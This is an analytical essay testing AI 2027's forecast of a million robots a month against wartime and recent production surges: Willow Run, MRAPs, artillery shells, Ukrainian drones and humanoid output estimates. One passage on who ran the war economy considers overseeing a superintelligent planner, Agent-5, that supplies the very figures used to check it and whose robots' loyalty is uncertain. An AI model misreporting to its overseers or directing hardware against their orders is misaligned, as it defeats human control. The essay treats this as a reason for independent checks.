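Tooling was the largest physical job. To stamp a part out of sheet metal, a factory needs a die, a heavy block cut to the shape of the part. According to the Ann Arbor District Library, the B-24 needed more than 30,000 dies, equal to eight or nine changes of car model, and 900 people worked day and night, seven days a week, to design the most important tools. Ford made its dies from hard steel, as it did for cars, while aircraft makers preferred softer metal. Steel dies lasted longer and were more precise, but they made the bomber harder to change, as the Detroit Historical Society's *Encyclopedia Of Detroit* notes, and the Army kept changing it. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame* counts eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, and more followed after production started.

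Ford and the government made a plainer mistake about housing when they assumed that tens of thousands of people would commute to a field outside a small town. In August 1942, two weeks before the first bomber was ready, state police evicted workers who were camping near the plant in unsanitary conditions. Federal officials had announced a permanent town of 6,000 homes in May. They cut it to 2,500 in August, and in October they agreed to the autoworkers' union's request to make it temporary. The first dormitories opened in February 1943 and the first family apartments six months later. Turnover across the industry was so high in 1942 that aircraft companies had to hire 2,100 people for every 1,000 they added to their workforce.

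Ford also tried to do too much in one building. In April 1943 it agreed to move some of the work to other manufacturers. Willow Run's workforce peaked at 42,506 that June and had fallen to 28,411 a year later, just after the plant's best months. Some of the lost jobs had moved to suppliers, but Ford had clearly also learned to use the plant's workers better.

A superintelligent planner could probably have avoided much of this delay. It could have built the dormitories along with the factory, foreseen that the Army would keep changing the plane, and designed the dies in days. But workers would still have had to cut 30,000 blocks of metal on machines that all the other weapons plants also needed. Willow Run took about 37 months to go from the letter of intent to producing a bomber an hour. At five times that speed, it would have taken between seven and eight months, slightly longer than AI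 2027 allows between the military's decision and the production of a million robots a month.

### Did car factories become bomber factories?

Scott Alexander also used the wartime bombers as a precedent in the interview with Patel. Ford built its Willow Run plane factory on farmland that Henry Ford owned, with about $200 million of government money. Willow Run is the usual example of a car factory that switched to planes, but it was a greenfield plant that had never been a car factory.

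Several of the carmakers' other famous war plants were also new. Rebecca Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* lists the industry's war plants of 1944 and marks many as new construction. The Dodge engine plant in Chicago cost $173 million and had about as much floor space as the entire American aircraft-engine industry had at the start of 1941. Chrysler's tank plant outside Detroit was farmland in September 1940 and had built its first tank by the following spring, so a new plant could start production quickly when the product was simple enough.

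Some real conversions were faster still. By General Motors' own account, Cadillac finished its first light tank 55 days after its last civilian car. The tank used two Cadillac car engines and Cadillac's automatic transmission, so the plant already made some of the most complicated parts. In January 1942, General Motors formed its Eastern Aircraft division from five idle plants near the East Coast. The division flew its first Navy fighter at the end of August and eventually built more than 13,000 planes. Thorpe's list also includes a Connecticut piano company that made gliders.

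Eastern Aircraft is probably the best wartime evidence for AI 2027, since its workers went from making cars to making combat planes within eight months. They copied planes that another company, Grumman, had designed and was already producing, and Grumman helped them learn. Agent-5 could give the same kind of help in every factory at once, but its robots would be new designs.

The official history allows a rough estimate of how much aircraft output came from converted plants, though wartime statistics don't separate it neatly from the output of new ones. The main contractors' floor space grew eight- or ninefold, so nearly nine-tenths of their peak space was space the industry hadn't had in 1940, mostly in new buildings and extensions. Subcontractors, many of which had switched from civilian products, made about 30 percent of all airframes by weight. If direct conversions such as Eastern Aircraft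 are added, converted plants can hardly have made much more than a third of the total. Willow Run alone produced 92 million pounds of airframe in 1944, according to GlobalSecurity's *World War II*, or about 8 percent of that year's output.

Conversion mattered more for other weapons. Military trucks and tanks resembled products that some factories already made. The trucks came largely from plants that had made trucks and cars, and makers of locomotives and railroad cars built many of the tanks.

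The historian Mark Wilson argues in *Destructive Creation* (2016) that business leaders worked hard to take credit for the war effort and played down the government's part in it. By the usual estimate, taxpayers paid for about two-thirds of the new wartime plant across all industries. Private investors would have to take much more risk than the banks did in 1940 to pay for AI 2027's zones. They might do so, because in 2028 they would expect robots to keep selling, while everybody in 1940 knew that demand for bombers would end with the war.

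The war suggests that how well an existing plant could convert to making robots depends on how much of a robot it can already produce. A car plant has a large building, a strong power supply, presses, welding machines and workers used to assembly lines, but it doesn't have the equipment to make a robot's joints. If suppliers can deliver enough joints, a converted car plant might do as well as Cadillac did. If not, somebody has to build or convert the parts factories first, as the aircraft industry had to do for engines and propellers. In 1940 two rival companies held all the patents for aircraft landing-gear struts and made practically all the struts. Officials had to bring in Ford, a General Motors division and at least three other companies to make enough.

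### Learning by doing

Wartime factories became much faster with practice. Economists call this learning by doing. They often describe it with a formula that goes back to a 1936 paper by Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who later helped to plan the wartime expansion:

hₙ = h₁ × n⁻ᵇ

In this formula, h₁ and hₙ are the labor hours needed to build the first and *n*th planes, and *b* sets how quickly the hours fall. If *b* is 0.32, each doubling of the total built so far cuts the hours per plane by about 20 percent, because 2^(−0.32) ≈ 0.8.

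Suppose a factory's workers put in 2 million hours a month and its hundredth plane takes 50,000 hours. At that point the factory makes 40 planes a month. The total number built doubles four times between the hundredth plane and the 1,600th, so the hours per plane fall to 50,000 × 0.8⁴, or about 20,500. The same workforce can now make almost 100 planes a month. But it has to build 1,500 planes to learn this much, which takes about 20 months. Hiring more workers would shorten the wait, though new workers would need training.

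Real plants improved at about this pace or faster. Consolidated's factory in San Diego needed 24,800 hours for a B-24 in January 1943 and 14,500 a year later. With *b* at 0.32, the plant's total output would have had to grow more than fivefold in that year to explain this drop, so better equipment and steadier supplies probably helped. Republic cut the hours for its P-47 fighter from 22,200 to 9,100.

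A superintelligence could learn some of this without building anything. It could use a simulation to work out where each tool should stand and which jobs should come first, and so start its factory at the speed a human-run plant reaches by its 1,600th plane. The example factory would then make almost 100 planes a month from the beginning and save most of those 20 months. Other lessons depend on facts nobody has recorded, such as which supplier's castings often crack, and the AI would have to make real parts to discover them. AI 2027's speed depends quite heavily on how the wartime gains divided between these two kinds of lesson, which nobody knows.

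Design changes undo part of the learning. The historian Jonathan Zeitlin's 1995 article *Flexibility and Mass Production at War* compares aircraft manufacture in Britain, the United States and Germany, where producers all had to balance long production runs against better planes. The Americans mostly kept their factories making standard models and sent the finished planes to modification centers, which added guns, armor or radios. More than 45,000 people worked in these centers at the peak. If Agent-5 changed its robots every few weeks, each change could undo some of the learning from recent production. It might do better to make one adequate robot design all year.

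### Did the war make factories more productive?

The usual learning curves may overstate how much practice raised productivity. The government sent its orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so an efficient plant would build more planes even if nobody there learned anything. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ethan Ilzetzki (2023) used monthly records from the aircraft industry to show that production lines that had built more planes than others had often already been more productive for a year.

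To separate cause from effect, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. When commanders wanted more bombers, orders rose at bomber plants in general, whether or not a particular plant was efficient. He therefore predicted demand on each production line from the output of all the other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital, rose by about a third of a percent within a year for each extra percent of demand. If the same relation holds for large changes, doubling demand would raise productivity by about a quarter.

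The gains were larger in plants that were already running their buildings and machines for unusually long hours. These plants couldn't meet new orders just by adding another shift, so they had more reason to change how they worked. They adopted assembly-line methods and sent more work to outside suppliers. When orders increased, absenteeism also rose less in plants where employees already worked long weeks. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". The finding supports AI 2027's assumption that huge demand can make factories more productive as well as busier. But the aircraft industry of 1940 had a lot of room to improve, because skilled mechanics were still fitting planes together almost by hand. A modern car or electronics plant probably has less room, since such plants have used assembly lines for decades.

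Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion about manufacturing as a whole. Field estimates that total factor productivity fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, or by about a tenth altogether, after rising by roughly 3 percent a year since 1929. Field mainly blames the sudden change in what factories made. Companies had to switch to unfamiliar products, while shortages and hoarding kept interrupting their work.

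He gives the example of an economy that makes only heavy bombers. Its costs per plane fall as it builds B-24s, jump when the factories retool for the larger B-29, and then fall again. An economist who visited at almost any time would see costs falling, yet the factories might be no more productive at the end than at the beginning. Whether they are depends on how many B-24s one B-29 is worth. A B-29 cost about three times as much on average, but only governments bought bombers, so there was no ordinary market price for comparing their value.

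The two findings are mostly compatible, because Ilzetzki tracks productivity on each production line as it builds the same model of aircraft, while Field includes the productivity lost in switching from one product to another. Suppose a worker made $10 worth of refrigerators an hour, moved to a bomber plant and at first made $5 worth of planes an hour, then improved to $8. Ilzetzki's method would show a 60 percent rise in productivity on the bomber line, while Field's would show the worker producing a fifth less than before the war.

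Field and Ilzetzki disagree more directly about what remained after the war. Field thinks most of the learning applied only to particular weapons and lost its value when production stopped. Ilzetzki finds that heavily used plants with large wartime output took out more patents over the next ten years, which suggests that some of the learning lasted. Field's wartime estimates depend on prices that the government controlled, and he puts more trust in his comparison of 1941 with 1948, when productivity was still below its 1941 level. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's arguments, while Rockoff calls Field's book persuasive in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*.

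Field's result is the more worrying one for a buildout that lasts less than a year. A converted plant makes nothing while workers change the machines, then makes its new product badly, and only later benefits from practice. In the war this sequence took years. Agent-5 would have to complete it in a few months, although its simulations might make the unproductive early stages much shorter.

### Who ran the war economy

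In AI 2027, AI both plans production and directs the workers who carry it out. In the war, different people did these jobs. Roosevelt announced the large goals, the Army and Navy chose the weapons, and the War Production Board divided up the materials. Private companies ran most of the plants, including most of those the government owned. Under the usual aircraft contract, the government repaid a company's costs and added a fixed fee. Officials could still intervene if things went badly, and the Army Air Forces more than once insisted that a company replace its executives.

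This arrangement was often inefficient. In March 1943 Charles Wilson, who headed the government's Aircraft Production Board, told Roosevelt that bad management was delaying aircraft. The Army Air Forces insisted that the problem was a shortage of materials. Each side had an interest in its own explanation, because Wilson's colleagues supplied the materials and the Air Forces defended the manufacturers. Hamilton Standard told the Air Corps in 1940 that it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers. A single planner with no monopoly to protect and access to every stockroom could have settled the dispute quickly.

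A single planner could still pursue the wrong goal. In 1939 General Arnold, the head of the Air Corps, spent his budget on complete planes and hoped Congress would soon pay for spare parts. The White House wanted as many planes as possible. By the summer of 1941 parts were so scarce that about a fifth of new planes were used to keep others flying. A target of a million robots a month could cause the same problem if nobody counted how many earlier robots still worked.

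Separate organizations sometimes caught each other's mistakes. In 1942 economists at the War Production Board argued that the military's plans were larger than the economy could manage, and after a bitter dispute the military cut them. The economists made mistakes too. Two of them, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, had estimated that the country couldn't build Roosevelt's 50,000 planes, but in 1944 it built nearly twice that many. Still, the economists had their own figures, and the generals had to answer them. Agent-5, by contrast, would supply most of the numbers anyone could use to check its plan.

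Under the Controlled Materials Plan, officials kept firm control of the war economy by allocating three metals, without having to manage any workshops. A government that wanted AI in its factories could divide the work in a similar way, letting Agent-5 run the plants while people decided each quarter how many chips and motors the plants received. To do this well, those people would need inspectors and statistics that didn't come from Agent-5, and they would have to accept a slower buildout whenever they withheld parts. The Army could tell that Ford was behind schedule by counting the bombers at Willow Run. Officials could count Agent-5's robots too, but they would need a different kind of inspection to find out whose orders the robots would follow.

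## Production surges since 2001

At the height of the Second World War, factories employed more than a third of American workers outside farming, compared with about 8 percent now. A country with so much less manufacturing might be unable to repeat the production surge of the 1940s even with a superintelligent planner. The best recent evidence comes from the production of armored vehicles for the Iraq war, artillery shells since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Ukraine's own drones.

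### Mine-resistant vehicles

In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 vehicles that could survive roadside bombs. The Marine Corps responded with Humvees with extra armor, and took another 21 months to order the first 144 Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles, or MRAPs, whose V-shaped hulls deflected blasts from below. According to Defense News' *30 Years*, Defense Secretary Robert Gates read about the vehicles in 2007 and was surprised to learn that bureaucracy had obstructed several attempts to buy more.

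In May 2007 Gates declared the MRAP the Pentagon's most important purchase. He also approved a DX rating for it, the highest priority a defense order can have. OpenBrain's contract with the Pentagon has the same rating in AI 2027. Sullivan (2009) reported in *Defense Acquisitions*, testimony to Congress for GAO, that companies built 10 vehicles in February 2007, 60 in May, 1,187 in December and 1,425 in February 2008. By July 2009 they had built 16,204, at a cost of about $22.7 billion, or $1.4 million each.

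Production reached more than a thousand vehicles a month seven months after Gates's decision. AI 2027 gives its zones about the same amount of time, and no other American weapons program since 1945 supports the scenario's timeline as well.

The Pentagon relaxed several rules to go this fast. The Army secretary waived a restriction on foreign armor steel. Officials ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began, and thousands more before it ended. They gave contracts to nine companies, bought four test vehicles from each, and dropped two companies that couldn't deliver or didn't meet the minimum requirements. A government workshop in South Carolina installed the radios, so the factories didn't have to wait for them.

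After that, the pace depended mainly on materials. Armor steel and tires looked likely to run short, so the Pentagon paid to expand production of both. Some manufacturers bought steel at their own risk before they had orders, and others bought or built new plants. The companies offered vehicles they had already designed and used many commercial parts, so nobody had to invent anything. The vehicles had faults that a slower program might have avoided. They were so heavy and clumsy off the road that the Pentagon had to buy a different version for Afghanistan. Mechanics also had to learn several unrelated designs.

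The MRAP is weaker evidence about quantity. American factories were making about 900,000 cars and trucks a month in 2007, so the program could draw on an industry hundreds of times its size, even at its peak. No comparably large industry makes robot joints. Sullivan also points out that the Pentagon can't give every program its highest priority and nearly unlimited money. In AI 2027, new missiles, drones and robot factories would all need that priority at once.

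### Artillery shells

In 2022 Ukraine was firing about 8,000 of the standard American 155mm shells a day, according to Task & Purpose. American factories were making about 14,000 a month, enough for less than two days. The Army began signing contracts for new capacity that year, but it has missed all the monthly targets it set in early 2024, which are listed in The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed*.

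| Date | Monthly target | Monthly output |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | None | 14,000 |
| 2023 | None | 28,000 |
| October 2024 | 60,000 | About 40,000 |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | About 40,000 |
| March 2026 | 100,000 (due October 2025) | 36,000 |

Minadeo (2025), in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*, noted that the Army was still reporting 40,000 in July 2025, nearly a year after it first announced that rate. The lower figure for March 2026 comes from the Pentagon's inspector general, so either output fell or the auditors counted more strictly.

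Money and paperwork caused little of this delay. Congress passed several rounds of emergency funding and let the Pentagon award Ukraine-related contracts without competitive bidding. The Pentagon often let companies start work before the two sides had agreed on a price.

The main bottleneck was the shell's steel body. One plant has to forge and machine the body before another fills it with explosive, and the filling plants are faster. The Army expected 30,000 bodies a month from a new General Dynamics plant in Mesquite, Texas. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) reports that the company bought machines designed for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt them to the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. The Army knew this was risky but thought it would be faster than ordering new machines. The plant opened in May 2024, and by March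 2026 it had cost the Army $469 million without making a single acceptable part.

This is a discouraging precedent for AI 2027, which relies on converting machinery to new products. The Army wanted a longer-range shell and got none from Mesquite. But a superintelligence might have seen at once that the machines couldn't make that shell, and might have suggested using them to make M107s, which have a shorter range but work.

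Older plants also fell short. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reports that the Scranton plant was making 15,000 shell bodies a month instead of 35,000 because of trouble upgrading its equipment, and a Canadian plant was making 10,000 instead of 15,000. The Army now hopes for 20,000 a month from Mesquite and wants other suppliers to make another 9,000. It expects those suppliers to be ready by December 2028, when the zones in AI 2027 are already making a million robots a month.

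Explosives and propellant are the next constraints. The United States closed its last TNT plant in 1986 and has since relied on imports. A shell holds about 11 kilograms of explosive, so 100,000 shells a month need roughly 1,100 tons. IMAO's *Oh No! What's The Normal Number?* (2026), a blog post and so a fairly weak source, reports that one plant near Montreal makes all American propellant charges, and that replacements are planned in Iowa and Arkansas. Such plants need blast-proof buildings and special equipment, so a car factory can't easily take over their work.

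Guns also wear out, and only one arsenal, at Watervliet in New York, makes barrels for American howitzers. Ukraine's use of one model created demand for more than 30 barrels a month, which the arsenal couldn't meet. In October the Army asked for other manufacturers and would give them three years to reach 10 a month, according to Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026).

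Europe has had similar trouble. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year and delivered about half by the deadline. European propellant makers get much of the cotton fiber for their nitrocellulose from China. France has doubled its output since 2022, from 30,000 shells a year to 60,000, and aims for 150,000 in 2029, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). That will take a new installation for casting explosives and two more machining units. But in October 2026 the only French company able to forge the shell bodies went into receivership, and the government is looking for a buyer.

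Better planning would help with that last problem, and the United States needs it too. GAO found in November that the Pentagon has no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to what the military needs (Peck (2026), in *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). An AI could write such a plan in an afternoon and warn that a vital forge was running out of money, but it would still have to wait for somebody to build the presses.

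### Ukrainian drones

Ukraine's drone industry began in 2022, when volunteers and soldiers started attaching explosives to small racing drones, which a pilot steers using video from a camera on the nose. The army was short of shells, and a drone that cost a few hundred dollars could hit a vehicle several kilometers away. The government began ordering them in large numbers in 2023, and that December President Zelensky promised a million for 2024.

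Ukraine made perhaps a few thousand of these drones in 2022, about two million in 2024 and about four million in 2025. The early figures are rough because nobody counted many of the workshops that made them. Steckler reports that Ukraine now makes hundreds of thousands a month and uses about 9,000 a day. Even if the estimate for 2022 is ten times too low, output grew about a hundredfold in three years, much faster than American aircraft production grew in the Second World War.

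The government helped by dropping import duties on drone parts, allowing manufacturers higher profits, and approving new models within weeks. The drones were also exceptionally easy to make. Each needs a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a small circuit board to control its flight, all of which hobbyists were already buying. A worker can assemble the parts at a bench with a soldering iron. To double its output, a workshop mostly needs twice as many people and parts. Labor is also cheap. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month.

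Most of the parts came from China, which has more than 80 percent of the world drone market. Ukraine now makes some of its own but still depends on Chinese suppliers, even though China has restricted some exports since 2023. Ukrainian output therefore grew partly because Chinese factories had spare capacity. Ukraine only had to build an assembly industry in those three years, because China had already spent decades building the industry that supplied it. The United States would be racing against China, and even some drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers.

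Ukrainian manufacturers also change their designs very quickly. Soldiers tell them what failed, often directly. When Russian jamming cut the radio link between pilot and drone, some manufacturers replaced it with a thin fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Others added AI guidance for the last part of the flight, which one company sells for $300 per drone. Engineers still spend hours making new software work on airframes that may be handmade, 3D-printed or mass-produced. Agent-5 could do this work in minutes and learn from every flight at once, so it might improve its drones daily. Larger drones, however, need catapults, which are scarce and break after about 20 launches.

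### Why some weapons surged

The vehicles and drones used parts that companies already made for civilian customers, and their output rose quickly. Shell output rose slowly, even though shells are simpler than either. A 155mm shell is a steel case full of explosive with a fuze at one end, and armies fired millions like it in the Second World War. But no civilian industry needs shell bodies or military propellant, so there was no civilian supply to draw on. The speed of these surges seems to have depended less on the weapon's complexity than on whether companies already made its parts in quantity.

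Missile production supports this view. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four missiles that the United States gave to Ukraine. One of them, the Stinger, is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile that dates from 1981. In May 2022 the Pentagon ordered replacements 20 days after Congress funded them, but it expected to wait until at least mid-2026 for delivery. It hadn't bought a Stinger for 18 years. Companies had stopped making some of the parts, and most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired.

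Production of the Javelin anti-tank missile rose by only 14 percent between 2022 and 2024, and production of a guided artillery rocket rose by 40 percent. Production of the newest Patriot interceptor, the most advanced of the four missiles Loidolt studied, more than doubled. The Army had bought over 1,000 of these interceptors between 2015 and 2021, and the manufacturer had begun expanding its factory in 2019. Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the crisis explain the difference. Four missiles are a small sample, and he didn't choose them at random, but the finding is consistent with shell and drone production, and with aircraft production in the 1940s, since British and French orders had given that industry a head start.

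The Pentagon's current plans follow the same pattern. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* gives a manufacturing lead time of 25 to 51 months for the most advanced missiles and interceptors. Lockheed Martin has a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to raise Patriot production from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030, or roughly 35 percent growth a year. Cheaper missiles should come sooner. Under a May 2026 agreement with Anduril, a newer weapons company, the Pentagon expects the first 1,000 ground-launched cruise missiles in 2027. These are still promises, and the Army had a promising schedule for shells too. In 2024 it expected to be making 70,000 to 80,000 a month by the end of the year, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*.

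### Where Agent-5's weapons would fall

Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest small attack drones that spies could smuggle into a country in large numbers and launch at data centers and bases from a few kilometers away. Ukraine carried out a very similar attack two months after AI 2027 came out, when it hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases. Making enough drones would be no obstacle, since Ukraine makes more than 117 every hour. Agent-5 could probably have tens of thousands within its six months, even if it had to pay far more for parts from outside China. Smuggling them might be harder, since Ukraine reportedly took a year and a half to prepare its attack.

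Undersea drones that follow nuclear submarines would take longer. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a few thousand might be enough, which is about as many vehicles as the MRAP factories built in three months at their peak. But each drone needs a pressure hull, sensitive sonar and a lot of energy. The power needed to move through water rises with roughly the cube of speed, so a drone needs about 64 times as much power at 20 knots as at 5. A nuclear submarine can keep up 20 knots for weeks, and a small drone following it would soon drain its battery. Agent-5 might post drones along likely routes to follow the submarine in turns, but it would then need more of them.

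Existing undersea drone programs have been slow. Boeing won a contract for the Navy's Orca, a very large one, in 2019 and delivered the first test vehicle at the end of 2023. Australia's Ghost Shark went from an agreement with Anduril in 2022 to a production contract in 2025. An AI could shorten the design work, but it would still have to test its drones in the sea and find factories able to build them. Building a few hundred by the end of 2028 seems possible, but several thousand seems unlikely.

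Interceptors vary the most. The Army has bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones, which cost less than $10,000 each and destroy slow attack drones like Iran's Shahed. Agent-5 could make many more of those. An interceptor that can stop a ballistic or hypersonic missile needs a powerful rocket motor and a seeker that can find a very fast target. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* calls solid rocket motors the biggest constraint on missile production. By one estimate that Loidolt cites, the motors' raw materials and components come from about 1,000 smaller suppliers. A better design could use less of whatever was scarce, but workers would still have to cast the propellant, let it cure and inspect it for cracks.

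The weapons Agent-5 could build within a few months are mostly small attack drones, which can't shoot down the missiles it warns the generals about. The drones could attack launchers on the ground, but an American plan to do that would make a Chinese first strike more likely. In the scenario, the new interceptors for intercontinental missiles don't appear until 2029. The insect-sized drones that appear alongside them would need motors and batteries far smaller than hobby suppliers sell.

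Agent-5 could reduce the problem by designing weapons around existing factories. Human generals usually ask for the best missile and wait for it, but an AI that knew every machine shop in the country might choose a worse missile that 500 of them could start making within a week. That would probably get more weapons to the troops in 2028 than designs that are generations ahead.

### What if the country's survival were at stake?

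The United States could have lost the Iraq war and kept its independence, and neither it nor France faced invasion when it ordered more shells. A government that expected a nuclear attack would surely try harder. It could pay for three plants in case two failed, divert steel from civilian customers, and let workers accept more danger. If the Army had bought new machines for a second plant while General Dynamics adapted the old ones in Texas, it might have far more shells today.

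The MRAP program already had top priority and almost unlimited money, and the Stinger order took only 20 days. Greater fear could have shortened the Stinger contract process by a few weeks at most, while the lack of parts and workers caused a delay of about four years.

Ukraine is the best test, because it has been fighting for its survival since 2022. It has increased drone production enormously but still depends on its allies for Patriot interceptors and much of its heavy artillery ammunition. It had every reason to make these itself but lacked the plants. Fear also affected its choice of weapons, as it used drones for jobs that shells would otherwise have done and later built cheap interceptor drones to save its missiles. Russia increased its shell output much faster than NATO countries did, partly because it had kept large ammunition plants from Soviet times.

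In 1982, the Pentagon ran an exercise called Proud Saber to test its mobilization plans. The analysis, which Loidolt quotes, concluded that a six-month industrial surge, almost exactly the period AI 2027 allows, would bring only a "negligible increase in production". Some parts took too long to make, there was too little specialized equipment, and some components were produced by only one subcontractor. Agent-5 could find substitutes for some of those parts and design the missing equipment, which the planners of 1982 couldn't do. But it would start with an even narrower set of suppliers. A study of 35 munitions in the 2010s found that 98 percent of the critical components deep in their supply chains had only one source.

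## Whether factories could reach a million robots a month

Most of the zones' output goes into more factories and the robots that help build them, so reaching a million a month depends much more on robots than on missiles. That should make the target easier to reach, because recent production surges were fastest where companies already made the parts for civilian customers. Robots share batteries, cameras, chips and bearings with cars and phones. The main exception is the gears in their joints.

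### Three years, divided by three or five

Alexander explained in the interview with Patel that the estimate starts from the wartime bomber plants. About three years passed between the decision to convert and the first factories making a bomber an hour. Superintelligences might do the same kind of job three times as fast, which gives a year. With the factor of five that Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer, it would take a little over seven months. The two estimates may have different starting dates. Alexander was counting from when the superintelligences start seeking robots, which could be late 2027, while the zones open around the middle of 2028.

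Alexander's main reason for expecting a speed-up is that the wartime program was "kind of a comedy of errors", and an AI could avoid the errors. It would also be better at logistics and at dealing with officials, who would be in a hurry because of China. Mass production would then add its own learning by doing. Alexander still called the growth amazing. He compared it with Tesla's car output, which he put at about a quarter of a million a month, and Kokotajlo replied that this was only a fourfold difference, for a single company. (Tesla built about 150,000 cars a month in 2024, so the difference is closer to sevenfold.)

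Patel objected that a 1940s bomber was much less sophisticated than a humanoid robot. Alexander answered that the bomber factories were also much less sophisticated than a modern car factory. Patel started to question whether conversion would be faster too, but they moved on to medicine without settling it. Both have a point. Unlike the Willow Run bomber plant, a car plant today has computer-controlled machines that an AI could reprogram overnight, but it still can't make a robot's joints.

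A bigger difficulty, which neither of them raised, is that three years was the time one plant needed to reach its planned rate, and the zones would need the output of about 23 such plants. Willow Run made about 42,000 tons of airframe in all of 1944. A million robots weighing 80 kilograms each come to 80,000 tons, and the zones would have to make that much every month. Dividing by five may be a fair guess for how fast one well-run plant could start up, but 23 plants would all be ordering the same gears and machine tools at once, as the bomber plants did in 1942.

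Alexander's best argument is that a superintelligence could assign a separate copy of itself to each of the 10,000 parts in a rocket's supply chain. He thinks SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, moved much faster than NASA partly because Musk stood over workers and asked why a part was taking so long, which he can't do for every part. Patel pointed out that SpaceX still needed two decades of experiments, many of which failed in unexpected ways. Alexander's argument seems to apply better to robots than to rockets, because several companies already make humanoids that work to some extent. A copy of Agent-5 at a gear supplier could find a better cutting sequence on its first day, but if the supplier also needed a second grinding machine, somebody would still have to build it.

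### What counts as a robot

The AI Futures Project doesn't specify which type of robot the factories make, and the difficulty of reaching a million a month depends greatly on the type. Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated world output in 2025 for five types. The last column shows how much the output of each type would have to grow to reach a million a month by itself.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Growth needed |
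|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 750-fold |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 150-fold |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 21-fold |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | None |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | None |

The world already makes several million robots a month if we count robot vacuum cleaners, which make up most wheeled robots. Agent-5 would have little use for those because its robots are supposed to help build factories, which would require robotic arms, driverless vehicles and machines that can use tools.

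In the interview, Alexander spoke of car factories making humanoids. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note on how fast AI could expand physical production, gives a good reason to start with humanoids, which is that most of today's equipment is designed for human workers. A humanoid can drive an existing forklift or turn an existing valve. But not every robot in a factory needs to be a humanoid. If the zones made 100,000 humanoids, 200,000 arms, and 700,000 drones and carts a month, they would fulfill the forecast as written, but humanoid output would have to grow only 75-fold and arm output about fourfold.

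Even a 75-fold increase is a lot in a year. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but it's easy to double an output of a few thousand, and most current buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. A million humanoids a month is the hardest version of the claim to meet and the one Alexander had in mind, so it is the best test.

### What human managers could do

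Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so that demand was almost unlimited and money was no obstacle. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build more robots. Their report is therefore a useful baseline for estimating how much a superintelligence would add.

They began with earlier surges, comparing each industry's yearly production multiplier before and after the shock.

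| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock raised the annual growth multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They then suppose the shock to robot demand comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that every nine months, which is a multiplier of about 2.5. If the shock raises the multiplier to between 3.5 and 5.5, output would reach 9 to 34 million humanoids a year after three years, which they round to 10–30 million.

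The result depends heavily on the choice of cases. The table makes drone growth look slow because its drone figure covers the whole world. Ukraine's own hundredfold growth in three years works out to about 4.6 times a year, almost the same as for synthetic rubber. But Ukraine drew on spare capacity in China, and no country has similar spare capacity for humanoid parts.

Denain and Rivière also asked how long it takes to build a robot factory and which parts would run out. In China, a new factory usually takes ten to twelve months, or six to nine if rushed. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, so American companies would do better to retool an old one, which takes roughly six to ten months. Ford, for example, switched a plant in Louisville from gasoline to electric vehicles in eight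 to ten months.

AI 2027's speed-up sounds less extreme beside these figures. Seven months is about a fifth of the 37 months Ford needed at Willow Run, but it's an ordinary time for retooling a car plant today. However, retooling ends when the first product comes off the line, while Ford's 37 months ran until the plant was making a bomber an hour.

Denain and Rivière estimated floor space from RoboFab, Agility Robotics' humanoid factory in Oregon. It has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year, but they assume it could really make 6,000, or about 0.09 per square foot. At that density, 12 million humanoids a year would need about 130 million square feet. American car plants make roughly ten million vehicles a year at about 0.1 per square foot, which implies about 100 million square feet, so the robots would need about a third more space than all the country's car assembly plants.

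This is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes an 80-kilogram robot takes as much factory capacity as a car. Benjamin Todd compares them by weight instead in *How quickly could robots scale up?* The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing about 135 million tons. If car factories could make half that weight in robots, they could produce about a billion a year. By Todd's method, making a million a month would take a little over 1 percent of the world's car industry, or perhaps an eighth of America's.

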